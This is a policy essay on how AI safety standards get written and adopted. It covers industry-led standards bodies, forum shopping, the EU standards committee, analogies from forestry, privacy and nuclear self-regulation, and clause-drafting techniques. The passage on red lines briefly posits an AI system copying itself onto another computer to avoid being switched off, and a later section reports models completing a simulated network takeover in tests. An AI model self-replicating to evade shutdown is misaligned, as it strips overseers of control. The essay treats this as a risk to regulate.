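An advocacy group could ask for 60 days as easily as 30, because it doesn't pay for the testing. But it builds no models, so it cannot adopt the standard it writes. The standard has no effect until somebody with power over developers, such as a hospital that buys software, an insurer or a legislator, wants them to follow it. Advocacy groups therefore have to create demand for a standard as well as write it.

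### A standards body run by three companies

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

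*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a proposed body, tentatively named in the title. Its standards would cover how developers test models before release, how they report safety incidents and how outside auditors qualify for certification. Nobody had yet said what it could do to members that broke the rules. Stan's outlet had not independently confirmed the plan. A news aggregator claimed in October that the Authority had already launched, but this is doubtful because the founders had not settled on a name or a chief executive in late September.

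The three companies followed the model of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokerage firms. Firms that deal with the public must by law belong to FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, must approve its rules. FINRA can fine or expel a firm, and expulsion normally ends the firm's business with the public, whereas a developer expelled from the Standards Authority could still release new models.

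The companies had also wanted federal oversight, but Stan reports that this version went no further because too few people in the administration backed a draft executive order. The remaining plan copies FINRA's rule-writing but not the law that requires firms to follow the rules.

Certifying auditors would fill a gap. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who makes decisions. A campaign group is likely to want stricter frameworks, but anyone can check whether a framework contains a numerical threshold or names an auditor.

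Many other developers would start outside the Authority. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with published policies on severe risks. Nine are not among the founders: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. The list includes no Chinese developers.

Meta and Nvidia seem reluctant to join common safety standards. Meta refused to sign the EU code of practice, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang would leave safe deployment to each company. Both companies have their own safety policies, so they seem to object more to sharing rules with other companies than to having rules at all.

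Starting with three members may still be sensible. All three already publish frameworks, so they could probably agree on stricter tests than they could if Meta were also a member. Stricter tests would reduce the risk of theft or an accident at those three companies. They would do much less about misuse, because people can turn to whichever company's model has the weakest safeguards.

### Choosing a lenient forum

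A developer that dislikes the Authority's rules could go to a friendlier body instead, which economists call forum shopping. Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole analysed this in *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006).

In one model of certification, a company asks a certifier to examine a technology whose quality buyers cannot judge. Some certifiers care mostly about buyers, while others give more weight to the company's interests. A certifier that is friendlier to the company approves more products, but buyers learn less from its approval. The company therefore picks the friendliest certifier whose approval will still persuade buyers.

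As a simplified example, suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and nobody knows it before the examination. A certifier approves every product above a pass mark it sets. Buyers know the pass mark, so they can work out that the average quality of approved products is halfway between the pass mark and 10.

| Average quality that buyers insist on | Lowest pass mark that satisfies them | Chance of approval |
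|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 100% |
| 6 | 2 | 80% |
| 8 | 6 | 40% |

The company chooses a certifier that approves everything if buyers are undemanding, and a strict one if they are demanding, even though it will then probably fail. It can also make a concession, such as a price cut. If the cut is worth one point to buyers who would otherwise insist on 8, they will settle for 7, and the company can use a certifier with a pass mark of 4. Lerner and Tirole conclude that companies with less attractive products need tougher certifiers or larger concessions.

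This is fairly reassuring if the buyers are also the people at risk, but in AI they often are not. A bank may insist on proof that a chatbot will not leak its customers' data but never ask whether the model would help someone make a weapon. Its supplier will then look for a body that is strict about leaks, and has no commercial reason to avoid one that is lenient about weapons.

AI companies already have more than one forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research, in 2023. Later that year IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, which promotes open development of AI. A developer that lets anyone download its models could expect more sympathy from the Alliance. But companies can join both, as Meta did, so the forums don't always compete.

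### Strict rules that hurt a rival

Companies sometimes want a strict rule because it costs a competitor more than it costs them. In a 1983 article on "bootleggers and Baptists", the economist Bruce Yandle described how businesses and moral campaigners can come to support the same rule. Baptists had moral reasons for supporting laws against Sunday alcohol sales, and bootleggers gained from those laws because their customers could not buy alcohol legally that day.

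The National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code, which many US states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 its members voted on a proposal to allow plastic pipe for electrical wiring, which would compete with steel pipe. Steel interests recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers argued that plastic pipe was a fire hazard, but the US Supreme Court held in 1988 that antitrust law could still apply to their packing of the meeting.

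An AI standard could have the same effect even if nobody packed a meeting. Suppose the Standards Authority required members to withdraw a model after a serious incident. A company that runs the model only on its own servers could comply by switching it off, but a company that has published the weights could not, because it cannot recall the copies. All three founders sell access to models that they run themselves, although Google and OpenAI have also published the weights of some smaller models.

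Such a rule might be good for safety anyway. Whether the drafters would accept another way of achieving the same protection is a better test than their motives. If developers of downloadable models offered to do much longer testing before release and the founders refused to consider it, outsiders would have more reason to suspect the founders. Fixed costs can also protect the founders from competition. A $1 million test is a small expense for Google but might bankrupt a start-up, so a standard is less likely to have this effect if it exempts models too weak to be dangerous.

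### When the government joins the companies

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit reported that the companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

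The accord included Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which were not founders of the Standards Authority, probably in part because it required little. Publicly traded companies already have board committees, auditors and financial controls, so the structure is familiar even if AI safety is a new subject for it. The requirements are still specific enough that an outsider with access could check whether a committee exists. The deadlines that the White House and developers agreed on in December cover much the same subjects.

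The companies may also have had something to lose by refusing, even without a strict law. ARI (2026), an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, complained in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases of advanced models based on "unspecified criteria". If so, each company had good reason to stay friendly with the White House. But such a threat is a poor way to make a text stricter, because a company can satisfy an official who has published no criteria by signing whatever he proposes, and campaigners cannot tell what else he would have accepted.

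California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would give private bodies a more definite role. Under an early version of the bill, the state's attorney general would approve private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", each with its own plan for reducing AI risks. A developer certified by one of them could use the certificate as a defence if sued over an injury or damage caused by its model. Later amendments changed the scheme.

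Supporters of this approach hope that several private bodies would compete to find better methods and could hire experts faster than a state agency. The obvious danger is forum shopping, because developers would choose and pay their own regulator. In the example above, the company chose the most lenient certifier because its buyers were undemanding. Here the company would want protection from lawsuits, and a lenient certificate would protect it as well as a strict one.

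The attorney general could prevent this by setting a minimum and withdrawing approval from lax organisations. The scheme would then be only as strict as that minimum, and the state would need its own experts to know when an organisation had fallen below it. The private bodies were supposed to solve the state's difficulty in hiring such experts.

### Who writes the European standards

The European Commission has much firmer powers over JTC 21, the committee writing the standards for the AI Act. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all of the committee's drafts. A year later, the Commission told the Ombudsman that the main problems included the level of detail in the technical requirements. Its checklist covers whether a standard leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether somebody else could repeat the tests. A committee that wants its text listed therefore has a reason to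 be specific, even if its members would prefer vague wording.

The Commission was less forceful about how strict the standards should be. In the same reply, it said it was not planning to write its own common specifications at that stage, but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. Members who disliked a draft therefore had less reason to fear what would happen if no standard was agreed.

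Companies may have more influence over JTC 21 than the formal rules suggest. *Bias Baked In*, a January 2025 report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that about 55% of the 143 experts it counted on the committee came from companies or consultancies. The Commission cites a questionnaire that the committee's own inclusiveness group sent out two months later, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

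Both figures could be right. An independent expert might be a consultant whose clients are AI companies, and a questionnaire counts only the people who answer it. Outsiders cannot check the figures because the committee's online platform shows which national standards body appointed each expert but not who employs them. The Commission says it has no record of affiliations either.

One engineer who drafts full-time may shape a text more than ten who attend meetings, so a headcount would not measure influence. Non-commercial groups hold some useful positions. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on quality and risk management. The trade union confederation ETUC leads the inclusiveness group, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group.

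The EU pays for much of the standards work done by ANEC, which represents consumers, and ETUC, which represents trade unions. Its grants average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC, but these cover standards on every subject, not only AI. A large AI company could spend as much on a few engineers.

In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about the committee's secrecy. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of meetings, and to apply rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission refused. It argued that the conflict-of-interest rules for those groups would bar companies that provide AI systems, and that the committee needs their expertise. It also said that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

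The need for expertise is a good reason to let companies take part, but not to keep their employees' affiliations secret, because an engineer can give the same advice after the public learns where she works. Whether to publish minutes is harder to decide, because experts might stop admitting weaknesses in their own products if every remark were public. But published minutes would also show who asked for a clause to be removed, and readers need that information to tell whether the committee dropped it for technical reasons or to win somebody's support.

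The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of 30 April 2026, identified a gap in the law. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that the public must have access to finished harmonised standards because they form part of EU law, but it has not decided whether the same applies to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. On 27 November the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent. By then the question mattered in practice, because EN 18286 had already gained legal effect.

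The secrecy is harder to justify for standards that deal with fundamental rights than for, say, the dimensions of a plug. In answers to Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Commission (2025) accepted that including fundamental rights in a product safety law "might appear as a new challenge". Experts on discrimination can assess a draft during the public enquiry, but the committee has made most of its choices by then.

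### How campaigners created a market for certified wood

The best-known standards body led by advocacy groups is the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC). Environmental groups, social organisations and some timber businesses founded it in 1993, after governments failed to agree on a forest treaty at the 1992 Earth Summit. The FSC now divides its votes equally among environmental, social and economic members, so timber companies cannot pass a rule alone. The American Forest & Paper Association, the main industry group, responded in 1994 with the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI).

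| | FSC | SFI |
|---|---|---|
| Control at the start | A mixed membership in which industry was a minority | The industry association |
| Outside audits | Compulsory from the start | Optional from 1998, later required for a certificate |
| Clear-cutting (felling every tree in an area) | Limits that vary by region and are generally tighter | Average cleared area of no more than 120 acres |
| Certified area in the US and Canada | Roughly 60 million hectares | Roughly 150 million hectares |

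The FSC could not make loggers join, so its supporters put pressure on the companies that bought the wood. The Rainforest Action Network campaigned against Home Depot, the largest American home-improvement chain, and protested at its stores. In 1999 the company promised to stop selling wood from endangered forests and to favor certified wood. This gave forest owners who had ignored the FSC's arguments a stronger reason to join.

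In *Governing Through Markets* (2004), Benjamin Cashore, Graeme Auld and Deanna Newsom compared how the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) was received in five places. Companies were more open to the FSC where they depended on foreign customers, as in British Columbia, or where a few large firms dominated the industry, as in Sweden. In the United States, with its large home market and many private owners, most of the industry preferred its own scheme. Swedish owners of small forests left the FSC talks and helped build a rival scheme. The reach of the same standard therefore depended on who could put pressure on the companies and landowners expected to follow it.

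The two schemes later became more alike. Christine Overdevest, in *Comparing Forest Certification Schemes* (2010), found that the industry scheme, SFI, raised its requirements in response to side-by-side comparisons published by campaigners. SFI added outside audits and moved to a separate board that includes people from outside the industry. So the FSC probably improved the management of forests it never certified.

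This effect is an important argument for strict standards with few adopters, because a count of the FSC's own certificates would miss it. But SFI's standard converged only partly with the FSC's, and environmental groups continued to criticise SFI for leaving companies too much discretion. Campaigners could have a similar effect on AI rules if they published a strict testing standard and compared the Standards Authority's rules with it every year.

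The FSC also had to compromise to grow, allowing products that mixed certified wood with other wood that met some basic conditions. Greenpeace, an early supporter, let its membership lapse in 2018 over concerns about how well the FSC worked in high-risk regions. Strict rules don't guarantee results either. Allen Blackman and colleagues (2018) found no clear evidence that FSC certification had reduced deforestation in Mexico.

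AI campaigners would find it harder to copy the Home Depot strategy. A retailer can switch wood suppliers, while a company that has built its software around one AI model may have few alternatives and high switching costs. Shoppers can also picture a felled forest much more easily than a failure to test an AI model for dangerous knowledge of biology.

### Why AI campaigners ask for red lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks governments to agree on a few absolute bans by the end of 2026, rather than on a complete standard. Narrow coverage suits advocates who cannot offer companies anything in return. A ban on letting AI control nuclear weapons takes one sentence to explain, and no company wants to oppose it publicly. Supporters who disagree about copyright, jobs or bias can all sign a request for it.

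Critics complain that the red lines stay vague. The Dumfries House Principles, for example, list self-replication as a red line. It would be ordinary use for an engineer to ask an AI system to start ten copies of itself to finish a job sooner, but most people would object if a system copied itself to a stranger's computer to avoid being switched off. Other cases are harder, such as a system that starts extra copies on its owner's machines without asking. A ban has to specify which of these cases it covers, who checks and what evidence is enough.

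Help with biological weapons raises a similar problem. A model that explains how viruses spread gives some help to everyone, including students. Drafters would need to choose a measure, such as how much the model improves beginners' performance on a dangerous laboratory task, and then set a numerical limit. Companies that endorsed the principle would start to disagree over these choices. The campaign postpones this dispute and may lose its broad support when the dispute begins.

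The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines shows that campaigners can get past this stage. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines asked for a total ban on one weapon, which diplomats could define as a mine set off by the presence, proximity or contact of a person. Canada invited willing governments to negotiate outside the usual forum, where the need for consensus had produced only weaker limits. In December 1997, 122 states signed, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. A similar coalition on AI would leave out the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for the gravest risks.

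Other advocacy groups ask for something closer to what companies already do. ARI wants the federal government to hold each covered developer's published safety framework to minimum standards. This has less moral force than a ban, but it specifies which document is covered, what developers must do and who enforces it. It would also address the weakness in California's SB 53 that lets a company lower its obligations by rewriting its framework.

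### The collapse of Do Not Track

A mixed group without a regulator behind it can fail even if the technical work is easy. In 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) brought together advertisers, browser makers, academics and privacy advocates to write a standard called Do Not Track. Users would change one setting to make their browser send every website a signal asking it not to track them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had encouraged the idea. In 2012 the advertising industry's main alliance promised at the White House to honour such a signal.

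The group quickly settled how a browser would send the "Do Not Track" signal, but disagreed about what tracking meant and what a website had to do when it received the signal. Advertisers were willing to stop showing adverts based on a person's browsing, but wanted to keep collecting much of the data. Privacy advocates wanted the collection to stop.

Microsoft then announced that its next browser would send the signal by default. Advertisers replied that a default did not express users' choices and that they would not honour it. They also stood to lose more data. They might have accepted losing data on the few people who search through their settings, but a default could have covered most users of a popular browser.

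Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher and one of the leading privacy advocates, left the group in July 2013. The advertising alliance left that September. Yahoo stopped honouring the signal in 2014, and the W3C closed the group in January 2019 without a finished standard.

If the Do Not Track talks failed, advertisers could go on tracking people as before, so they lost nothing by leaving. Members of Congress had introduced bills to require Do Not Track, but none passed, and the FTC could not require it on its own. Once the threat of a law had faded, advertisers had little reason to keep the promise they had made at the White House.

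A similar signal succeeded later. In 2020, browser makers, publishers and researchers launched Global Privacy Control, a signal that the user does not want a website to sell or share their data. California's privacy law already gave residents the right to refuse the sale of their data, and the state's rules require businesses to treat the signal as a valid request. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case that the state's attorney general had brought partly because the company ignored the signal.

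The comparison is imperfect because the newer signal is also narrower. It covers the sale and sharing of data, while privacy advocates had wanted Do Not Track to stop most collection. The newer signal may therefore have succeeded because the law penalized refusal, because the request was narrower, or both. The law seems more important, since advertisers had already refused a fairly modest version of Do Not Track when they had no obligation to accept it.

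### Whether industry-led texts are always weaker

Industry-sponsored standards do seem to be weaker on average. Nicole Darnall, Hyunjung Ji and Matthew Potoski compared environmental labels in *Institutional Design of Ecolabels* (2017) and found that labels sponsored by industry tended to have weaker rules than those with independent sponsors. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which did not appear to reduce its members' pollution, is consistent with this. However, two exceptions show when companies write demanding rules.

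Visa, Mastercard and other card companies wrote the security standard that shops must follow if they handle card numbers. It is long and specific, covering encryption, passwords and regular scans for weaknesses. The card companies can fine a bank if a shop it serves breaks the rules, and the bank can pass the fine on to the shop. The card companies were strict because shops paid most of the cost of complying, while card companies and banks stood to lose from fraud.

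The American nuclear industry went further and wrote strict rules for itself. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its inspectors regularly visit and grade each plant, and the grades affect what the plant's owner pays for insurance. Joseph Rees's book about the system, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), is named for the companies' belief that another serious accident anywhere could close every plant in the country. When the government regulator shut down the Peach Bottom plant in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty, the Institute pressed the owner's board to act, and the company's senior executives left.

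AI developers have some of the same incentives. A disaster caused by one company's model could lead to harsh laws for all of them, which may be one reason for the Standards Authority. But the nuclear companies mostly served separate regions and did not compete for customers, so they could share their mistakes freely. They also had a regulator that could close a plant. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same customers, and a report of one company's safety incident could help the others win business.

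The card companies' position may be easier to reproduce. An insurer that covers damage caused by AI, or a cloud provider that would share the blame for it, could demand strict testing because the developer would pay for the tests. Industry would still lead, but through different companies from those that have proposed such a rule.

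## Drafting methods that ease the trade-off

A committee can sometimes avoid choosing between a strict standard for a few developers and a mild one for many. It can change how it decides, by using a neutral tie-breaker or supermajority voting. It can also change the text, for example by giving different parties different duties or by delaying the duties until enough parties have joined.

### A common floor with a shared test

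*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses companies' rules on hacking to show that the risk thresholds they promised at the Seoul summit are hard to compare. Google DeepMind's threshold is based on outcomes, and a model reaches it by helping attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's "High" threshold is based on abilities, such as automating an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. A model with that ability could cause no severe harm if few criminals could use it, so it could reach OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic had put off setting a threshold for hacking, then left hacking out when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Companies also often rely on private tests, so outsiders cannot check whether a model has reached a threshold.

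The difference mattered in April 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all 32 in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI treated the model as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. Anthropic could still take precautions, but its policy had no hacking threshold that would require them.

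Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold and one procedure for measuring whether a model has reached it. Companies could still set stricter thresholds. For hacking, any model that can complete the simulated attack at all would trigger extra safeguards. The researchers chose this threshold because no model released before 2026 had completed the attack, and because a limit such as a 5% success rate would be harder to defend. Every tester would use the same software and the same allowance of 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), because models get further with a larger allowance.

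The rule still needs work. The authors base it on the lower end of a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true success rate, so that a single lucky run won't trigger it. But with the type of interval they chose, one success is enough to raise the lower end above zero and trigger the rule. The rule is also likely to miss a model that succeeds only occasionally if testers make few attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail all of ten attempts about 60% of the time, but all of 50 attempts only about 8% of the time. The authors say testers must fix the number of attempts in advance, but the committee would have to choose a number large enough to catch such a model.

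Their floor for automated AI research shows how a common minimum can end up lenient. Anthropic's threshold is twice the normal rate of AI progress for a year. OpenAI's is five times the normal rate for "several months", which the authors take to mean three. Over those periods, both rates add one extra year of progress. The authors adopt OpenAI's version, which they consider less demanding. They calculate that Anthropic's progress up to Mythos Preview was about 2.7 times its earlier rate, so the model did not cross the floor. A company that kept up this pace for a year because of AI's own contribution would exceed Anthropic's threshold but never reach the common one.

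Some dangers have no usable test, so drafters would first have to agree on what to measure. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) suggests breaking each dangerous capability into "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills it requires. For example, a model that attacks networks by itself must be able to find a weakness and exploit it. Testers can check for these skills more easily than for the "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons mentioned in an early OpenAI policy, which reasonable people could interpret differently.

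Pistillo wants companies to agree on a list in the Frontier Model Forum, and wants bodies such as ISO and NIST to refine it with other interested parties. Companies could then start without waiting about three years for an ISO standard. Pistillo acknowledges that experts may never agree on which skills lead to catastrophe, and suggests starting with those they do agree on. The danger is that companies would write the first version, which would be hard to change under a consensus rule.

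A shared test makes the threshold much more specific, but it does not settle how strict the standard is. The proposal calls for "enhanced safeguards" without listing them, so two companies that cross the threshold could respond very differently. Anterola and colleagues describe their hacking floor as "verifiable now but not yet enforceable". Outsiders can run the simulated attack, but they need the company's records to check who can use a model or how often users get round its safeguards. Somebody would need the power to demand those records and punish false claims. California's SB 53 penalises a developer only for breaking its own framework, so Anterola and colleagues look to the EU code of practice or a successor to SB 53 for enforcement.

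### Chapters that parties can sign separately

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) has three separately written chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. This allowed xAI to sign only the safety and security chapter. xAI objected to the copyright rules and might have refused a single text entirely, as Meta refused the whole code. Separate chapters can help a standard cover more subjects, because drafters don't have to delete a disputed subject to keep a party that dislikes it.

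They also let a party avoid duties it would have accepted as part of a package. The developer in the earlier example gains 5 units from rules on biological weapons. If it would lose 7 units from rules on discrimination, it rejects a single text containing both, but separate chapters still secure its agreement on weapons. If it would lose only 3, it accepts the single text, but given separate chapters it signs only the one on weapons. Splitting the text therefore helps only if the objector would have rejected the single text, and the committee rarely knows whether it would have.

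The AI Act limits the damage in xAI's case, because the Act's transparency and copyright duties still apply. xAI also gave up some conveniences, such as the transparency chapter's ready-made form for documenting a model. A purely voluntary standard, such as the one Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, has no such law behind it, so a company could sign only the least demanding chapter and still advertise itself as a signatory.

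Drafters can make the most important chapter compulsory, or require a minimum number of chapters. The 1980 United Nations convention on certain conventional weapons keeps its rules on each kind of weapon in separate protocols, and a state that joins must accept at least two of them. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the Council of Europe's convention on AI instead gives parties a choice on one subject, the private sector, which includes the companies that build most advanced models. Counting signatories would overstate agreement in either case, so reach has to be measured chapter by chapter.

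### Strict duties for some, light duties for others

The EU code also has tiers. Its safety chapter applies only to the few providers whose models pose systemic risk, so a start-up with a modest model can sign the code without paying for the evaluations that the largest developers need.

In the earlier example of ten developers, this mix of duties removed more risk than either a strict or a mild standard alone, but the three developers with strict duties accepted them willingly. Tiered standards usually assign the strict duties to the most dangerous developers, who may be the least willing to accept them.

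Drafters then have to decide what puts a developer in the upper tier. Computing power is the easiest criterion to measure. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty led by the United States and China to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, require approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. To make the limits enforceable, it would also bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 advanced AI chips, worth about $500,000, outside monitored sites.

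These tiers are far stricter than the EU's. The authors estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The draft treaty would ban a new training run of either size, while the EU's systemic-risk duties start at 10<sup>25</sup>. The authors say nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and they prefer to err on the low side.

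Any fixed threshold of computing power also becomes outdated as better algorithms and data let developers build more capable models with the same number of operations. Models in a standard's lightest tier could therefore become dangerous even if its wording stayed the same. Scher and colleagues would let the parties change the thresholds and restrict some research into better algorithms. A standards committee could not easily police research, so it would need a test of capability, such as the simulated attack, alongside the count of operations.

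Tiers can also depend on who may use a model. Anterola and colleagues estimate that a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the harm from cybercrime if the public could use it, and about $0.3 billion if the developer admitted only vetted customers. They take $1 billion as the benchmark, and meeting it would require cutting criminals' access to about 1.5% of its level under public release. The figure for vetted customers relies on their own guesses about how well vetting works, so it is a target for auditors to check rather than a finding. Still, unlike tiers based on size, tiers based on access let a developer reduce its duties by restricting who can use the model. Developers that publish their models for download don't have that option.

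### Rules that wait for enough parties

According to Anterola and colleagues, Google DeepMind says that its precautions protect society effectively only if other developers take similar ones. A company that believes this may refuse to go first. A minimum-participation clause addresses this by making a text binding only once a set number or share of the parties has accepted it.

McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, analyse such clauses with a simple model. Everyone receives a benefit *b* for each party that contributes, and each contributor pays a cost *c*. If *s* parties contribute:

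**A contributor's gain = b × s − c**

**An outsider's gain = b × s**

Suppose three developers are considering an expensive testing standard. Each developer that complies pays 5 units and makes a disaster less likely, which is worth 2 units to each of the three.

| Developers that comply | Gain for each that complies | Gain for each that does not |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 |
| One | −3 | 2 |
| Two | −1 | 4 |
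| Three | 1 | – |

Complying is worthwhile only if all three developers do it. Without a clause that delays the standard until all three have signed, the standard fails, because a developer whose two rivals comply gets 4 by staying out and only 1 by joining. With the clause, the third developer can't benefit from the others' testing without complying itself. Once the other two have signed, it gets 1 by signing and 0 by refusing, so it signs. The standard then covers all three developers and is as strict as before.

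Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, use a related model to explain why countries accept minimum participation clauses in most environmental treaties even though they would like to benefit from others' efforts. To take effect, the Montreal Protocol needed at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. A treaty protecting the north-east Atlantic needed all 13 parties.

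In laboratory experiments, McEvoy and colleagues let players vote on the minimum number of members and then decide whether to join. When the group did best with everyone in, coalitions formed most of the time. When it did best with only half in, coalitions formed in just over half of the trials, and only about half of those were the best size. Their explanation is that many people dislike seeing outsiders earn more than members and will give up money to prevent it. A closely related article, *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), reports that players often deliberately blocked coalitions that would have been profitable. Developers may behave differently from players in a laboratory, but a company has commercial reasons to resent a main rival that stays outside.

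A clause that delays a treaty until every party has ratified it gives the last one great bargaining power. The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by 55 countries with 55% of the relevant 1990 emissions. After the United States refused to ratify, the protocol could hardly take effect without Russia, and it took effect only in 2005, more than seven years after governments had agreed the text. A low minimum avoids this problem but gives countries no assurance that others will join. The Council of Europe's AI convention takes effect after five ratifications, including three by Council members, so five small countries with no leading AI developer could bring it into force.

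The clause in an AI standard would therefore work better if it were based on the share of the most capable models rather than the number of signatures. But the clause only gets parties to sign. Once the standard binds all three developers, a developer that secretly skips the tests gains 4 instead of 1, so the others still need a way to catch it.

### A defined way out

A party may refuse a strict text because it fears being trapped in it, and a right to exit can make the same text acceptable. Suppose a developer expects to gain 2 units a year from a standard if its main rival joins, and to lose 6 a year if the rival stays out, which it thinks is 30% likely. If signing binds it for five years, it can expect to lose 2 units on average over that period. If it may leave after one year when the rival hasn't joined, it can expect to gain 5.2.

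Exit terms matter even more for agreements that limit AI development itself, since nobody knows how long the limits should last. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined earlier weapons and environmental treaties and found that none defined when its purpose was achieved and the whole treaty should end. Most covered only early withdrawal by individual members or a fixed term.

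| Treaty | Way out | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| New START, on nuclear weapons | Ten years, with an extension of up to five | The parties extended it; Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has expired |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Six months' notice, citing extraordinary events | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, which many members do not recognise |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Withdrawal after extraordinary events | The United States left in 2002 |
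| Paris climate agreement | One year's notice, after the first three years | The United States left, rejoined and gave notice again |

Each kind of exit has a weakness. A fixed term ends on a clear date, but the danger may not have passed by then, and developers who expect the limits to lapse can prepare to expand quickly. A right to leave after extraordinary events protects a country's independence, but the country itself decides which events count as extraordinary.

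Finke recommends a combination, assuming that China and the members of NATO sign a limit on the computing power used to train models. The limit would apply at once and last for five years. Meanwhile, a new organisation would work out conditions for relaxing it safely, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. The parties would have to approve those conditions, and if they could not agree, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. A country could also leave after extraordinary events on four months' notice. The fastest construction of a leading data centre has taken roughly that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

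The limit is most vulnerable in the fifth year. If extending it requires agreement, a party that wants it to lapse only has to withhold consent. Review dates have the same problem. A short notice period also has a drawback, because other parties can rely less on a promise that a rival can drop in four months.

A testing standard could include an exit that depends on something outsiders can verify, such as whether a specified share of leading developers has failed to adopt the standard by a certain date. Anthropic created a looser exit for itself when it rewrote its pledge to pause. If the original pledge had stated when it would stop applying, other developers would have known in advance how far they could rely on it.

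### One clause drafted three ways

Suppose the testing committee needs a clause on whether a new model could help somebody make a biological weapon. A vague version for every developer might read:

> Developers should, where appropriate, assess whether advanced models could meaningfully assist in creating biological weapons, and take proportionate measures.

A strict version for a few developers might read:

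> No developer may release a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations unless an outside laboratory has shown, in a controlled trial, that the model less than doubles beginners' success at harmless laboratory tasks chosen by the committee.

A third version combines a common floor with a tier:

> Before release, every developer must run the committee's test of biological knowledge and publish the score. If the model outscores the average expert, the developer may offer it only to vetted users until an outside laboratory runs the committee's controlled trial and finds that the model less than doubles beginners' success rate.

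| | Coverage | Strictness | Specificity | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague for all | Advanced models, which the clause does not define | Almost none | Very low | Probably nearly everyone |
| Strict for few | Only the largest models | High | High, once the committee has designed the trial | Uncertain, and possibly only the careful companies |
| Floor plus tier | Every model, with the trial reserved for the most knowledgeable | Light for most, high for the leaders | High, once the committee has designed both tests | Probably wide for the test, uncertain for the trial |

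The third version covers small models with extensive biology knowledge, which the strict version misses. A small company could afford its knowledge test, and an outsider with access to a model could run the test even if the developer never signed. Companies could still sell to vetted users during the trial, so they have less reason to refuse than under a complete ban. Developers of downloadable models would find the clause much harder to accept, because they cannot vet the people who copy the files.

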